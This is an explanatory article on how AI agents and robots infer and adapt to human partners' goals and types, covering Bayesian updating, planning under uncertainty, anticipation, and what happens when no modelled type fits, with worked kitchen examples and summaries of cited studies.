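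Ahmad and colleagues tested a learned representation in games with people. Their agent divides a partner's play into learned skills and has a response for each. It earned between 22% and 47% more than HiPT, a rival method.

An agent may also learn to anticipate its partner without a separate summary. To test for this, *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026) infers the partner's predicted action from the change in the partner's position in the agent's prediction of the next state. Position alone can't distinguish a cook who will wait from one who will put an onion in the pot, so this mainly tests predicted movement.

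### Programs as types

A language model can write candidate types after the partner has acted. *Modeling Others' Minds as Code* (Jha, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes one such method, ROTE, in which a language model takes a record of an agent's moves and writes many short Python programs that could have produced them, such as a program for patrolling a grid anticlockwise. ROTE then weights the programs with Bayes' rule and averages the predictions of the most likely ones.

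Each program predicts a single action. ROTE gives that action a probability of 1 − ε and divides ε equally among the others, so one unexpected move does not rule a program out. With six actions and ε = 0.1, the predicted action has a probability of 0.9 and each of the others 0.02. A sequence of ten moves is therefore 45² = 2,025 times as likely under a program that predicts all ten correctly as under one that predicts eight.

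Jha and colleagues asked ten people to act out ten simple routines in a grid world with coloured blocks. Another 25 people watched 20 steps of a player's moves and predicted the next five. ROTE was about as accurate as these observers and more accurate than behaviour cloning. It did better than the observers on repetitive patterns, such as "move up if possible, otherwise down", but worse on purposeful tasks, such as moving all the pink blocks to a corner.

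The players had instructions to follow a routine, so short programs probably fit their behaviour unusually well. Even so, a flexible program format worked better for people than a strict one, although the strict format had been good enough for scripted agents.

### Asking a language model what the partner will do

A simpler approach is to ask a language model to predict the next action. Szlatincsán, Ziliotto and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Observe, Share, or Predict?* on 1,000 household tasks. A robot and a simulated human, each controlled by a language model, shared a home but could not exchange messages about their plans. In some runs, the model had to predict its partner's next action before choosing its own.

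Even with complete information about the home, the two Llama models predicted the wrong kind of action more than half the time. Some of the correct predictions only identified what the partner was already doing, so Szlatincsán and colleagues also used a stricter score that did not count these as anticipation. Asking for predictions lowered the success rate in 15 of 16 combinations of model and available information, though the longer instructions may have contributed.

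Language models can also mispredict how people respond to a lasting partnership. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026) compares people with language models simulating them. People cooperated in 56.1% of decisions when they kept the same partner and in 28.5% when their partners changed. The largest drop among the models was from 93% to 88%, and some models cooperated more when partners changed. An AI that relied on such a model would greatly underestimate how much people's behaviour depends on whether they keep the same partner.

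### Adding a record of past behaviour

Some systems combine a language model with a separate calculation that tracks the partner. *Adaptive Theory of Mind for LLM-based Multi-Agent Coordination* (Mu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that tracks how deeply the partner reasons. A partner at depth 0 ignores what the AI will do, and a partner at depth 1 or 2 assumes that the AI is one depth lower. A language model predicts the partner's action at each depth. In one version of the system, each wrong prediction multiplies the weight of that depth by e⁻¹, or about 0.37. With two possible actions, this is the same as applying Bayes' rule with each depth treated as a type whose predictions are wrong about 27% of the time.

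In a game where two agents score only if they choose different options, agents with mismatched depths often failed completely. For example, two agents at depth 1 each expected the other to switch after a failure, so neither did. The adaptive agent scored at least 70 of a possible 75 points with partners of any fixed depth. In Overcooked, with a mixture of artificial partners, it finished the task in an average of 48 or 49 steps, depending on the version, while agents of fixed depth took 56 to 65. But a conventional agent trained with a population of partners also took 49.

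Goel, Ellendula and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Partner Modelling enables Adaptive Replanning for LLM Coordination*, track the partner's current skill, such as chopping or plating, instead of a complete policy. In the initial belief, each skill's probability is proportional to the number of times the partner seems to have completed it so far, plus one. If there are six skills and the partner has chopped three times and plated once, chopping starts at 4/10, plating at 2/10 and each of the others at 1/10.

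The agent then multiplies each belief by the probability of the partner's recent movements under that skill. It doesn't know how the partner carries out a skill, so it uses its own way as an approximation. This calculation requires no language model. The language model chooses the agent's next action, and its instructions include the current belief.

In the August 2026 experiments, the agent identified its partner's skill correctly 79% of the time in an open kitchen, 71% in a ring-shaped one and 61% in one where neither cook could work alone. ProAgent, an existing language-model agent without this kind of Bayesian belief, scored 78%, 71% and 60%, so the Bayesian updating barely improved accuracy.

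The new agent did make better use of them. It interrupted its work when the partner did something that didn't fit a belief the agent was confident in. In the open kitchen, it chose or continued an unsuitable task in 20% of the cases where its belief was correct, compared with 41% for ProAgent. Agents trained by reinforcement learning still scored higher in most settings. Goel and colleagues wrote the list of skills by hand, and all the partners were artificial.

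### Predicting a human collaborator's next move

ALMANAC, released in June 2026, is a dataset for testing predictions about people who are working together. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Humans' ALMANAC*, recruited 50 people and paired them for the Map Task, an established exercise in social science. The *Guide* has a map with a marked route, and the *Follower* must draw that route on an unmarked copy of the map. They can communicate only by typing. In 13 of the 25 pairs, the Guide could also watch the drawing in progress.

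The sessions produced 2,987 actions. The participants paused three times during the task to describe their thinking. Afterwards, they explained each of their actions in their own words. For each action, they also chose labels for how well they understood the team's goal, what they thought their partner had understood, and what they themselves were trying to do.

Chen and colleagues gave six language models the history of a session and a profile of the participant, and asked them to predict the participant's next action. A Follower could send a message, draw, erase, undo or start again. In a separate test, the models predicted the labels the participant had chosen. Two small models had received extra training, or *fine-tuning*, on other ALMANAC sessions. The table shows how often the models were right about Followers.

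| Model | Next action, drawing visible to Guide | Next action, drawing hidden | Follower's own aim, drawing visible | Follower's own aim, drawing hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 56% | 59% | 60% | 59% |
| Claude 4.6 Sonnet | 47% | 54% | 56% | 55% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 46% | 54% | 56% | 52% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44% | 51% | 55% | 53% |
| Qwen3-4B, fine-tuned | 56% | 54% | 65% | 70% |
| Qwen3-30B, fine-tuned | 52% | 52% | 54% | 54% |

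Random guessing among five kinds of action would be right 20% of the time, although always guessing the most common kind would do better. When the Guide could see the drawing, the smallest model predicted next actions as well as GPT-5.5, so a few sessions of the same task helped about as much as using a far larger model. When the models also received the participant's own labels for the coming action, GPT-5.5 improved by only two percentage points, to 58% and 61%.

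The models were better at predicting what Followers thought their partner had understood. Without fine-tuning, they chose the right label 67% to 76% of the time. But in the average test session, participants chose "understood and aligned" for about 65% of their actions, so a model could do fairly well by always giving that answer. The models were also given the participant's earlier labels, which an AI would not normally have for its partner.

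Guides could only send messages, so every model predicted the type of their next action perfectly. But the models identified what a Guide was trying to do only 23% to 33% of the time. Chen and colleagues suggest that Guides plan the route and keep track of the Follower's progress but put little of this into their messages.

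## How should the AI act while it is still unsure about its partner?

An AI usually has to act before it is certain of its partner's type. It can commit to the best response to the most likely type, or hedge with an action that is useful whatever the type. It can also wait for the partner to act, or probe by taking an action that makes the partner's next action reveal more about the partner's type.

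### What waiting is worth

Suppose a human cook is making either onion soup or tomato soup, and the AI has to prepare the ingredients for one of them. The team earns 10 points if the AI's choice matches the cook's recipe and nothing otherwise. The AI can also wait for the cook to do something that reveals the recipe, but the team loses one point if it waits.

If the AI gives the likelier recipe a probability of *p*, committing to it earns 10*p* points on average. Waiting always earns 10 − 1 = 9, so committing is better only if *p* is above 0.9. At 0.7, the AI would earn 7 points on average by committing and 9 by waiting. The gain from observing before choosing is called the *value of information*, and here it is 10 − 10*p*. The AI should wait if this gain is larger than the points lost by waiting.

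A partner's next action seldom reveals its recipe with certainty. Suppose the action points to the right recipe only 80% of the time, and the AI can wait just once. If *p* is 0.7, the AI will choose the recipe the action points to, so it will be right 80% of the time and earn an average of 8 − 1 = 7 points, the same as if it had committed immediately. If *p* is above 0.8, a single action can't change the AI's choice, so waiting doesn't help even when there is no penalty for it.

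Hedging can replace waiting or reduce the points lost by waiting. Suppose the AI has no time to wait but could prepare a plain broth worth 6 points with either recipe. This would be better than committing whenever *p* was below 0.6. Alternatively, the AI could fetch a plate, which both soups need, while it watches the cook. If this reduced the loss from waiting to 0.2 points, the AI should commit at once only if *p* was above 0.98.

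Waiting doesn't help if the cook's next step is the same for both recipes, such as fetching a pot. The AI could then probe by fetching the pot itself, so that the cook's next action has to involve an onion or a tomato. If probing reduced the score by two points in all, the AI would earn 8, and probing would beat committing whenever *p* was below 0.8. A robot can also ask, and the robot in *Knowing When to Ask* (2026) combines questions with cues from the person's behaviour.

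If wrong guesses do no harm, the AI has no reason to wait. Fern and colleagues proved their bound on mispredictions for this case, where the user can ignore unsuitable help without loss.

### Planning with future beliefs

In a longer task, the AI has to compare many sequences of actions, and its beliefs will change along the way. Albrecht and colleagues describe a general method for this, called *Harsanyi-Bellman Ad Hoc Coordination*, or HBA. It calculates the expected payoff E of each action *a* the AI could take after the history H:

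E(a | H) = Σ b(θ | H) · π(h | H, θ) · Q(a, h | H)

The sum covers every type θ on the AI's list and every action *h* the partner might take. The belief b(θ | H) is the one that Bayes' rule gives after H. Q is the value of the two actions together:

Q(a, h | H) = Σ P(s′ | s, a, h) · [u(s, a, h) + γ · max E(a′ | H′)]

This sum is over every possible next state s′, and the maximum is over the AI's next action a′. Here u is the immediate payoff, γ is the discount factor, and H′ is the history with *a*, *h* and s′ added. Each formula uses the other, so the calculation builds a tree of possible futures. The first formula comes from Harsanyi's analysis of games with types, and the second is the Bellman equation, the standard equation of sequential planning.

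The AI recalculates its beliefs along every branch of the tree. In the soup example with a fully revealing action, waiting leads to two branches, one where the cook reaches for an onion (probability 0.7) and one where the cook reaches for a tomato (probability 0.3). On either branch the AI would know the recipe and earn 10 points, so waiting is worth 10 − 1 = 9. If the AI kept its belief at 0.7 on both branches, it would expect only 7 − 1 = 6 points from waiting and would commit immediately. HBA needs no separate rule for exploration because the calculation already includes what each action will reveal.

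This works only if the partner's true type is on the list and the AI looks far enough ahead. When the cook's actions are 80% reliable, committing at 70% confidence and waiting once are both worth 7 points. But if the AI can wait twice and the first action contradicts its belief, it will be only 63% confident in the other recipe, and a second wait will be worth more than committing. The option of a second wait raises the value of the first to about 7.3 points, but an AI that looks only one step ahead will miss this gain. Albrecht and colleagues accept that deliberate exploration can still be useful when the AI's look-ahead is short, or when it learns new types during the interaction.

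A short look-ahead can also make the AI explore too much. With the partner who may never forgive, an AI that considers only the next round or two may play D for the immediate payoff, because it doesn't count all the cooperation it could lose in later rounds.

The computation needed to look ahead grows exponentially with the number of steps. In Overcooked, each extra step multiplies the number of possible sequences by 36. Chance events and additional types add more computation. Albrecht and colleagues suggest sampling, in which the AI simulates only some of the possible futures. *Leveraging the Value of Information in POMDP Planning* (2026) uses the value of information to reduce the effective branching.

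### Cheaper rules

The rule that takes the least computation is to act as if the partner were certain to be the most likely type. Suppose the AI gives three types probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. The best response to the first is to fetch an onion, and the best response to the other two is to fetch a plate. Under this rule the AI fetches the onion, which is the right choice only 40% of the time.

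The AI could instead choose the action most likely to be right, which is the plate, at 60%, but this doesn't account for how many points each action would earn. If the onion earns 10 points with the first type and the plate earns 5 with the others, the onion is worth 4 points on average and the plate only 3.

A third rule, called *hindsight optimization* or QMDP, does take the stakes into account. For each type, it calculates an action's value as if the AI will know the type from the next step onwards, then averages these values, weighted by the AI's current beliefs. It takes much less computation than HBA because the AI can solve the problem for each type separately and doesn't have to work out how its beliefs will change.

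The weakness of this rule is that it gives an action no extra value for revealing information. Suppose the AI is 70% sure of the recipe. It can commit to that recipe, idle or probe. Idling loses one point and reveals nothing, because the cook is fetching a pot that both recipes need. Probing loses two points and reveals the recipe. The rule assumes that the AI will know the recipe at the next step whether it idles or probes, so it values idling at 9 points, probing at 8 and committing at 7, and the AI idles. If the cook then does something else that both recipes need, the AI's beliefs stay the same and it idles again, although probing would have been better.

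### Helping with several goals at once

Hindsight optimization suits tasks in which the person keeps providing information anyway. *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming* (Javdani, Admoni and colleagues, 2017) applied it to shared control, where a person steers a robot arm with a joystick and the robot adds movements. In the usual approach, predict-then-act, the robot doesn't help until it is confident of a single goal. With hindsight optimization, it can help earlier. For example, if three objects lie ahead, the robot can move the hand forward, closer to all of them. If the hand is midway between two equally likely objects, no movement helps with both, so the robot leaves the choice to the person.

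Javdani and colleagues assume that the user has a fixed goal and ignores the robot's help. They update the robot's belief about that goal using only the joystick inputs, not the arm's movement. Otherwise the robot could move towards a likely object, treat its own movement as evidence that the user wanted that object, and become more and more confident without any new information.

A study compared the two approaches with ten people, who each picked up three objects. Hindsight optimization was significantly faster and required less joystick movement. However, participants felt more in control with predict-then-act and tended to prefer it, though the preference was not statistically significant. One complained that the robot seemed to have "a mind of its own". Some participants let the robot do most of the work, while others kept resisting it.

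The advantage was clearer in a harder task, in which 23 people guided a fork to one of three bites of food. The fork had to point downwards for every bite, and turning it was tedious because the joystick could control only two kinds of movement at a time. The robot could help with this before it knew which bite the person wanted. Hindsight optimization took 18.5 seconds on average. The predict-then-act robot took 29.4 seconds to become confident enough to start helping, and by then the user had usually done the hardest part. People succeeded more often with hindsight optimization and liked it better. Its main fault was that if the robot had misjudged where a bite was, it kept pulling the fork back to the wrong place while the user tried to correct it.

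In a third study, 28 people tied ribbons around four boxes while a robot stamped them. The robot had to choose a box that the person wasn't using. Javdani and colleagues compared three versions of the robot and analysed 26 trials with each. The first stamped the boxes in a random order and had collisions in 12 trials. The second chose a box once it was 50% confident of the person's goal and then stopped monitoring the person, which led to collisions in 8 trials. The third used hindsight optimization, kept adjusting its movement, and had no collisions.

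But hindsight optimization was also the slowest version, mainly because constant replanning slowed the arm. The task took 65.9 seconds with hindsight optimization, 60.6 with predict-then-act and 58.6 with the random order. Participants gave lower ratings after a collision, but beyond that, ratings did not differ significantly between versions of the robot.

### Steering the partner towards a revealing choice

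A robot that uses hindsight optimization never probes its partner. Javdani and colleagues consider this an advantage in shared control because people get frustrated when a machine treats them as a source of answers. A robot can probe less intrusively by doing work that has to be done anyway. In *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition*, Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues (2026) look for what they call *critical decision points*, states in which people with different goals would do different things next.

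For example, suppose a person may be making a salad or a stew. Both need kale, so the robot can't tell which meal it is when the person fetches some. The robot fetches the other ingredients that both meals need and doesn't add anything to the bowl or the pan. The person then has to put the kale in one or the other, which reveals the meal.

The robot scores possible futures by how much the person's actions would reveal and by whether its own actions would be useful for many meals. To limit the number of futures, it looks four moves ahead and considers only the five most likely actions at each move, which gives at most 5⁴ = 625 sequences.

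Ghose and colleagues tested this with a simulated person who could be making any of 30 meals. A meal took 18.7 steps on average if the robot made no mistakes. Their method added 0.70 steps. A robot that mainly tried to learn as much as possible about the goal added 7.02, and Bayesian Delegation, which acts on the most likely goal, added 11.0. When the robot scored actions only by how many meals they suited, it identified the goal well but wasted steps by avoiding anything specific. Probing is therefore worthwhile mainly when it also advances the task.

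They also ran two trials with a physical robot, in which one of the researchers played the human cook. Their method needed one extra step in one trial and three in the other, while the alternatives needed between seven and ten. In one trial, the robot that tried to learn as much as possible fetched an onion while the person was making a smoothie. Neither test shows how a person who knows nothing about the method would respond to this kind of steering.

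### Preparing responses before the partner arrives

An AI can also do the heavy computation in advance. In *Anticipatory Bayesian Policy Selection for Online Adaptation of Collaborative Robots*, Görür, Rosman and Albayrak (2019) gave a robot a library of 20 policies for helping a worker inspect and store products from a conveyor belt. Under some policies, the robot steps in quickly when the worker seems to need help, and under others it waits or points at the product as a reminder. Each policy already reacts to short-term changes, such as the worker becoming tired or distracted, so the robot only has to choose the policy that suits the worker's lasting characteristics.

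Görür and colleagues first simulated 16 workers with extreme levels of expertise, stamina, attention and willingness to accept help. They ran every robot policy with every worker for 50 tasks, or 16,000 tasks in total, and recorded the workers' behaviour and the rewards. When the robot meets a new worker, it uses these records to estimate which of the 16 the worker most resembles. After each task, it updates this estimate and chooses a policy for the next task.

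The robot chooses the policy most likely to earn more than the best average reward it currently expects, even if that policy's own average is lower. Suppose one policy always earns 5 points, and another earns 9 with probability 0.4 and nothing otherwise. The first can't earn more than 5, so the robot tries the second, although it averages only 3.6. This rule makes the robot explore while it is unsure of the worker, but it ignores how bad the result will be if the gamble fails.

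After six tasks with a new simulated worker, the robot did about as well as the best policy for that worker. Görür and colleagues then replaced the simulated worker every 30 tasks without telling the robot, and compared the robot with one that always used the best single policy overall. Choosing from a library of policies raised the success rate from 84% to 92%, reduced the average task time from 30.5 to 26.0 seconds, and lowered the number of times workers warned the robot to stop from 75 to 31. The robot can't switch policies during a task, so a bad choice lasts until the task ends.

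In *Reinforcement Learning for Human-AI Collaboration via Probabilistic Intent Inference*, Lin, Ghoreishi and colleagues (2025) also moved the work into training, but they taught the AI a single policy that takes the AI's beliefs as input. In their test, an AI and a simulated human share a maze and have to visit nine locations between them. Each visit is a subtask that earns 100 points, and every step loses 2 points. The AI can see where the human is, but not which location the human is heading for.

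The model of the human has two levels. At the lower level, the human takes the best step towards the current subtask with probability 0.925 and each of the three other steps with probability 0.025. At the upper level, the human chooses the next subtask partly sensibly and partly at random. The human follows the same rule for choosing subtasks throughout the game, even though the current subtask changes.

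The AI's input is 22 numbers. Four give the players' positions, nine show which subtasks are finished, and nine give the probability that the human is pursuing each subtask. Lin and colleagues proved that the probabilities of the next input depend only on the current input and the AI's action. The problem is therefore an ordinary MDP whose states include the AI's beliefs, and a standard learning algorithm can train a network to estimate the value of each action. Like HBA, the trained AI can account for how its beliefs will change, but it doesn't have to search a tree during play.

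Lin and colleagues compared this AI with the three rules that need less computation. They also tested each method when the AI knew the human's subtask and when it had no information about it.

| Method | AI knows the subtask | AI infers the subtask | AI has no information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning over beliefs | 776.1 | 775.2 | 773.4 |
| Action most likely to be right | 769.0 | 768.5 | 763.4 |
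| Likeliest subtask | 768.7 | 763.1 | 754.5 |
| Average over subtasks | 769.2 | 764.5 | 754.8 |

Planning over beliefs was best in every case, but the differences were small. When the AI knew the subtask, planning over beliefs led by about 7 points, the penalty for three or four steps. Since there was no uncertainty about the current subtask, this lead probably came from planning for what the human would do afterwards. Uncertainty mattered more to the likeliest-subtask and averaging rules, which take less computation. Without any information, they lost about 14 points each, while planning over beliefs lost less than 3. This maze is a mild test, though, because an AI that guesses wrong loses only a few steps and can still complete another subtask.

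An agent can also learn when to wait or probe by training with partners who adapt to it.

### Acting before the partner does

Once the AI has predicted what its partner will do, it has to decide whether to act on the prediction immediately or wait until the partner has acted. Suppose acting early saves S seconds if the prediction is right and loses L seconds if it is wrong. If the prediction is right with probability *p*, acting early saves time on average when *p* is above L / (S + L). For example, if a right prediction saves three seconds and a wrong one loses one second, the AI should act early whenever *p* is above 0.25.

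Huang and Mutlu (2016), in *Anticipatory Robot Control for Efficient Human-Robot Collaboration*, measured these gains and losses with a robot arm that prepared smoothies. Twenty-four people each ordered five fruits, one at a time, from a menu of twelve. They wore eye-tracking glasses, and the robot used their gaze to predict the next request. It planned a movement when its confidence score reached 0.36 and started moving at 0.43. It moved further towards the fruit as the score rose, but picked it up only after the person had asked for it. The same people also ordered from a robot that waited for each request, and which robot they used first varied from person to person.

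The robot predicted 67 of the 120 requests correctly, or 56%, compared with about 8% to 13% for random guessing. In eight of the other cases it made no prediction, because the person hadn't looked at the menu before ordering.

| Robot | Delay before moving to the right fruit | Time from request to grasp |
|---|---|---|
| Waited for the request | 0.48 s | 8.8 s |
| Anticipated, prediction correct | 0.05 s | 5.4 s |
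| Anticipated, prediction wrong or missing | 0.52 s | 7.4 s |

A correct prediction reduced the delay by 0.43 seconds, and a wrong or missing one increased it by only about 0.03. By this measure alone, anticipating would save time if more than about 7% of predictions were right. Even when the prediction was wrong, the time to grasp was shorter than with the waiting robot, partly because about half of the wrong predictions were for a fruit next to the right one on the menu. Anticipation saved an average of 2.5 seconds per request.

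Errors did little harm here because the robot stopped before picking up the fruit. Putting the wrong fruit in the blender would have done far more harm, so the robot would have needed much more confidence before acting.

People also rated the robot that moved early, in anticipation, as more aware of what they wanted, and eight said they preferred it. Two preferred the robot that waited. One of these two found it "freaky" that the anticipating robot could almost guess what they wanted, and the other had seen it set off in the wrong direction.

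## What happens when the partner fits none of the types?

The AI cannot use Bayes' rule to discover that every type on its list is wrong, and usually none will exactly match a real person. *RecBayes* (2025) treats adapting to an unknown team as a separate problem from recognizing a known one.

### Becoming certain of the wrong type

Suppose the AI's list contains only types A and B from the kitchen example, who fetch an onion with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.3, while the real partner does so with probability 0.55. The AI starts out considering A and B equally likely, so its first forecast is also 0.55, which is correct, but watching the partner then makes the forecast worse.

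Each onion raises the log odds of type A by ln(8/3), or 0.981, and each plate lowers them by ln 3.5, or 1.253. The average change per action is 0.55 × 0.981 − 0.45 × 1.253, or about −0.024, so the AI's belief drifts towards type B.

This drift is slow compared with the random ups and downs, and for a long time the AI may become sure of either type. The table shows how often it would be more than 95% sure of each.

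| Actions seen | Sure of type B | Sure of type A | Sure of neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 46% | 31% | 23% |
| 1,000 | 73% | 21% | 6% |
| 10,000 | 98% | 1% | under 1% |

In about three out of four cases, the AI is nearly certain of something false after only 100 actions. *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (2014) describes a similar effect, in which a Bayesian can become strongly convinced that one of two equally bad candidates is better.

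Once the AI is sure the partner is type B, it expects the partner to fetch a plate 70% of the time, so the AI always fetches an onion. The pair then ends up with one of each only 45% of the time, compared with 55% if the AI had always fetched a plate.

### Belief settles on the nearest type

The general rule is that belief settles on the type with the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence from the partner's true behaviour. If the partner takes action h with probability p(h) and a type does so with probability q(h), the divergence is:

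D = Σ p(h) · ln(p(h) / q(h))

In the example, D is 0.159 for type A and 0.135 for type B, so the drift per action is 0.024. Both types are wrong by 0.25 about the chance of an onion, but type A is further from the partner because it gives plates a probability of only 0.2, and the partner keeps fetching them.

*The Bayesian Way* (2025) gives typical conditions for a finite list of types. Every type must start with a probability above zero, every divergence must be finite, and one type must be nearer than all the others. If the partner takes an action to which every type gives a probability of zero, Bayes' rule divides zero by zero and gives no answer.

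In 1966, Berk became the first to study where belief goes when the model is wrong, according to *Performance Bounds for Parameter Estimation under Misspecified Models* (2017). *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics* extends the rule to much larger sets of candidates. In *On Posterior Concentration in Misspecified Models*, Ramamoorthi, Sriram and Martin (2013) show with examples that this extension can require extra assumptions. With infinitely many candidates, belief can keep moving from one bad candidate to another forever.

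Most of these results apply to independent observations from a single distribution, which describes a memoryless partner seen repeatedly in the same state. Over a whole game, the nearest type also depends on which states occur, and therefore on how the AI plays.

### When a wrong type does no harm

An error about the partner matters only if it changes what the AI does. In the kitchen, a partner who fetches onions 90% of the time isn't type A, but the AI's best response is the same as for type A, which is to fetch a plate. That is the best response to any partner who fetches onions more than half the time, but the AI's belief eventually settles on type A only if the partner fetches them more than 56.1% of the time. So the AI permanently makes the wrong choice only with partners who fetch onions between 50% and 56.1% of the time, and this reduces its success rate by at most 12 percentage points.

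Albrecht and colleagues studied when an AI with the wrong types can still complete a longer task. In one example, the partner repeats L, R, and the task ends when the AI chooses the same action as the partner. The AI's list contains one type that always plays R and another that repeats L, R, R. Each predicts the partner's action correctly only about half the time. Yet the AI finishes by the second round, because both types predict R for that round and the partner plays R.

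If the only type on the list plays R, L, R, L, the AI chooses the wrong action every time and never finishes, though it always predicts success on the next move. Albrecht and colleagues call a list *critical* if it can keep the AI in such a cycle.

To find general conditions, they compared the AI with an informed AI that always knows the partner's true type. If the list isn't critical, the following guarantees hold:

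- If the informed AI has some chance of finishing, so does the AI with the list, provided that it chooses only actions that really can lead to the end of the task.
- If the informed AI is certain to finish, so is the AI with the list, provided that it enters only states the informed AI might also enter.
- If neither AI cares about speed, both are equally likely to finish, provided that the AI with the list chooses only actions the informed AI might also choose.

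None of these guarantees limits how long the task takes. For that, Albrecht and colleagues use *probabilistic bisimulation*, a concept from the automatic verification of computer systems. Suppose a designer can sort the game's states into groups, with finished states kept apart from unfinished ones. Suppose also that, from any state in a group, both AIs have the same probability of moving into each group. Both start in the same state, so after one step they have the same probability of being in any given group, and this remains true after every later step. They are therefore equally likely to have finished by any given time, even if they choose different actions.

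Existing programs can check this condition efficiently, but only if the designer knows the partner's true behaviour. The check is therefore useful before deployment, for example with simulated partners, but not when the AI meets a stranger. It also covers only whether and when the task ends, not how many points the AI earns along the way.

A more practical safeguard is to add to the list a model that learns from the partner's actions. In the kitchen, this could be a type whose chance of fetching an onion is the fraction of onions among the partner's fetches so far, counting one imaginary onion and one imaginary plate at the start. After 50 actions, this type would typically be around 100 times as probable as type B, and the AI's forecast would be close to 0.55.

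### Testing whether a type could be right

The AI can also test a type directly during the interaction. In the kitchen, it only needs to count what the partner fetches. A type B cook would fetch about 30 onions in 100 trips, and the chance of fetching 55 or more is less than one in a million. Counting can fail if a type's probabilities change from step to step. For example, a type that fetches an onion and then a plate has the same totals as a partner who fetches the plate first.

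Albrecht and Ramamoorthy (2019), in *Are You Doing What I Think You Are Doing?*, developed a test for any type, including types that depend on the whole history. The AI updates the test as the game goes on:

1. It records each of the partner's actions and the probabilities that the type gave to all the possible actions at that step.
2. It draws an action at random from those probabilities. Over time, these draws form a reference sequence, an example of what the type might have done.
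3. It scores the partner's sequence and the reference sequence for how well they fit the type, and averages the difference between the scores over the game so far.
4. It generates more sequences from the type, 50 for example, and compares each one with the reference sequence in the same way. These comparisons show what differences to expect if the type is correct.
5. It fits a curve to the expected differences. If the curve's height at the partner's difference is less than 1% of its peak, the AI rejects the type.

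The curve is a bell curve that can lean to one side, because the differences are often lopsided early in a game.

One score takes each action the partner took, divides its probability under the type by the probability of the type's most likely action, and averages the results. Type B fetches a plate with probability 0.7 and an onion with probability 0.3, so a plate scores 1 and an onion scores 0.3/0.7, or 0.43. A real type B cook would average about 0.83, while the partner who fetches onions 55% of the time would average 0.69. Another score compares how often the partner took each action with how often the type would have taken it.

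Albrecht and Ramamoorthy first tried the test on artificial partners whose action probabilities changed randomly from step to step, regardless of what the AI did. They ran 1,000 interactions of 10,000 steps each, half with the correct type and half with a wrong one. The test was often right at nearly 100% of the steps, whether the partner had 2, 10 or 20 possible actions. With 10 generated sequences instead of 50, it still averaged 90%, and increasing the number to 100 sequences improved accuracy little or not at all.

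The frequency-based score did very badly at detecting wrong types when used alone. Over a long game, all of these random partners took each action about equally often, so their totals looked the same.

The test was less reliable with partners who reacted to the AI. It generally accepted correct types, but had mixed success rejecting wrong ones. If a type is wrong only about how the partner would respond to something the AI never does, the test can't detect the error. Accuracy improved when the AI acted at random and so saw more of the partner's responses, but it remained fairly low for partners controlled by neural networks. Some of those networks behaved almost identically, so telling them apart would have taken much more evidence.

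If the AI keeps rejecting its types, Albrecht and Ramamoorthy suggest that it try new ones or switch to a default such as the *maximin* strategy, which gives the best result if the partner does the worst thing possible. In a shared kitchen, an AI using the maximin strategy might do all the work alone.

### Making less confident forecasts

A less drastic response is to keep the model but trust it less. Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018), in *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions*, did this for a small drone flying around a walking person. The drone uses the Boltzmann model. Researchers usually treat that model's constant β as a measure of how rational the person is, but Fisac and colleagues treat it as a measure of how well the model currently describes the person. Someone the model describes badly may still be behaving sensibly, for example by avoiding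 a coffee spill that is missing from the drone's model.

The drone considers about ten values of β and updates their probabilities with Bayes' rule after each of the person's movements. It gradually discounts older movements, since how well the model fits can change from moment to moment. When low values of β become more probable, the forecast spreads over more of the room. The drone rejects any path with more than a 1% estimated chance of collision at any point, so a wider forecast makes it leave more space around the person.

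In a simplified example, β is either 3 or 0, and both values start out equally likely. The person can step forward, left or right, and stepping forward is worth one point more than stepping to either side. With β = 3, the person steps forward with probability 0.91, and with β = 0, all three steps are equally likely. The first forecast for a forward step is therefore 0.62. If the person then steps left, the probability that β = 3 falls from 50% to 12%, and the forecast for a forward step falls to 0.40. Two forward steps after that would bring the probability that β = 3 back to 50%.

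The same method would help in the kitchen. With β = 0, onions and plates each have a probability of 0.5, and the divergence from the real partner's behaviour is only 0.005. If the AI added this random type to its list, its belief would settle on it instead of on type B, a sign that neither of the original types fits.

Fisac and colleagues tested the method on 48 recorded walks by 16 people, with a simulated drone flying through the same space. They compared this adaptive drone with two others whose confidence stayed fixed, one high and one low. When people walked straight to a known goal, all three drones did about equally well. When people walked around a spill that wasn't in the drone's model, the adaptive drone almost always kept a safe distance and reached its own goal sooner than the others. When people headed for an unknown goal, it kept about the same distance as the others but was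 several seconds faster. Because the walks were recorded, nobody could react to the drone, and the method also assumes that people don't react to it.

A driver who makes room for a merging car breaks that assumption. Tian, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *Safety Assurances for Human-Robot Interaction via Confidence-aware Game-theoretic Human Models*, therefore used a model in which the other driver either leads or follows. They applied it to a safety monitor, a program that takes control when a crash is possible. A traditional monitor guards against anything the other driver could physically do, which makes the car very hesitant. Theirs ignores very unlikely manoeuvres while the model fits the other driver's behaviour, and goes back to guarding against every possible manoeuvre when it doesn't.

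In simulated roundabouts, the new monitor intervened about a fifth as often as a traditional one when the other driver behaved as the model predicted. With a distracted driver who ignored the robot car, it intervened almost as often as the traditional monitor, and there were no collisions. When Tian and colleagues removed the confidence estimate, the car collided with the distracted driver in 25% of the interactions.

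A good model of the driver was also necessary. When the monitor used the confidence estimate with a model that ignored the robot's influence on the driver, confidence stayed low and the monitor intervened about as often as the traditional monitor.

*Online Update of Safety Assurances Using Confidence-Based Predictions* (2022) applies the method to neural networks that predict a driver's steering and acceleration. The network's forecast is a bell curve, which the robot widens when the network has been predicting badly. The method can therefore work with predictors that don't explicitly model what the person wants.

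### Estimating what the partner can do

*Learning When to Cooperate Under Heterogeneous Goals* (2026) observes that research on ad hoc teamwork has mostly assumed that partners differ only in style. A partner's style in one task may be a poor predictor of what they do in the next. In *Partner Capability Estimation for Task-Agnostic Adaptation in Ad-Hoc Teamwork*, Tisnikar, Swieczkowska and colleagues (2026) instead estimate what the partner can do, which they expect to stay the same across tasks. If a person always leaves the heavy box to the robot, it matters whether they prefer this or can't lift the box.

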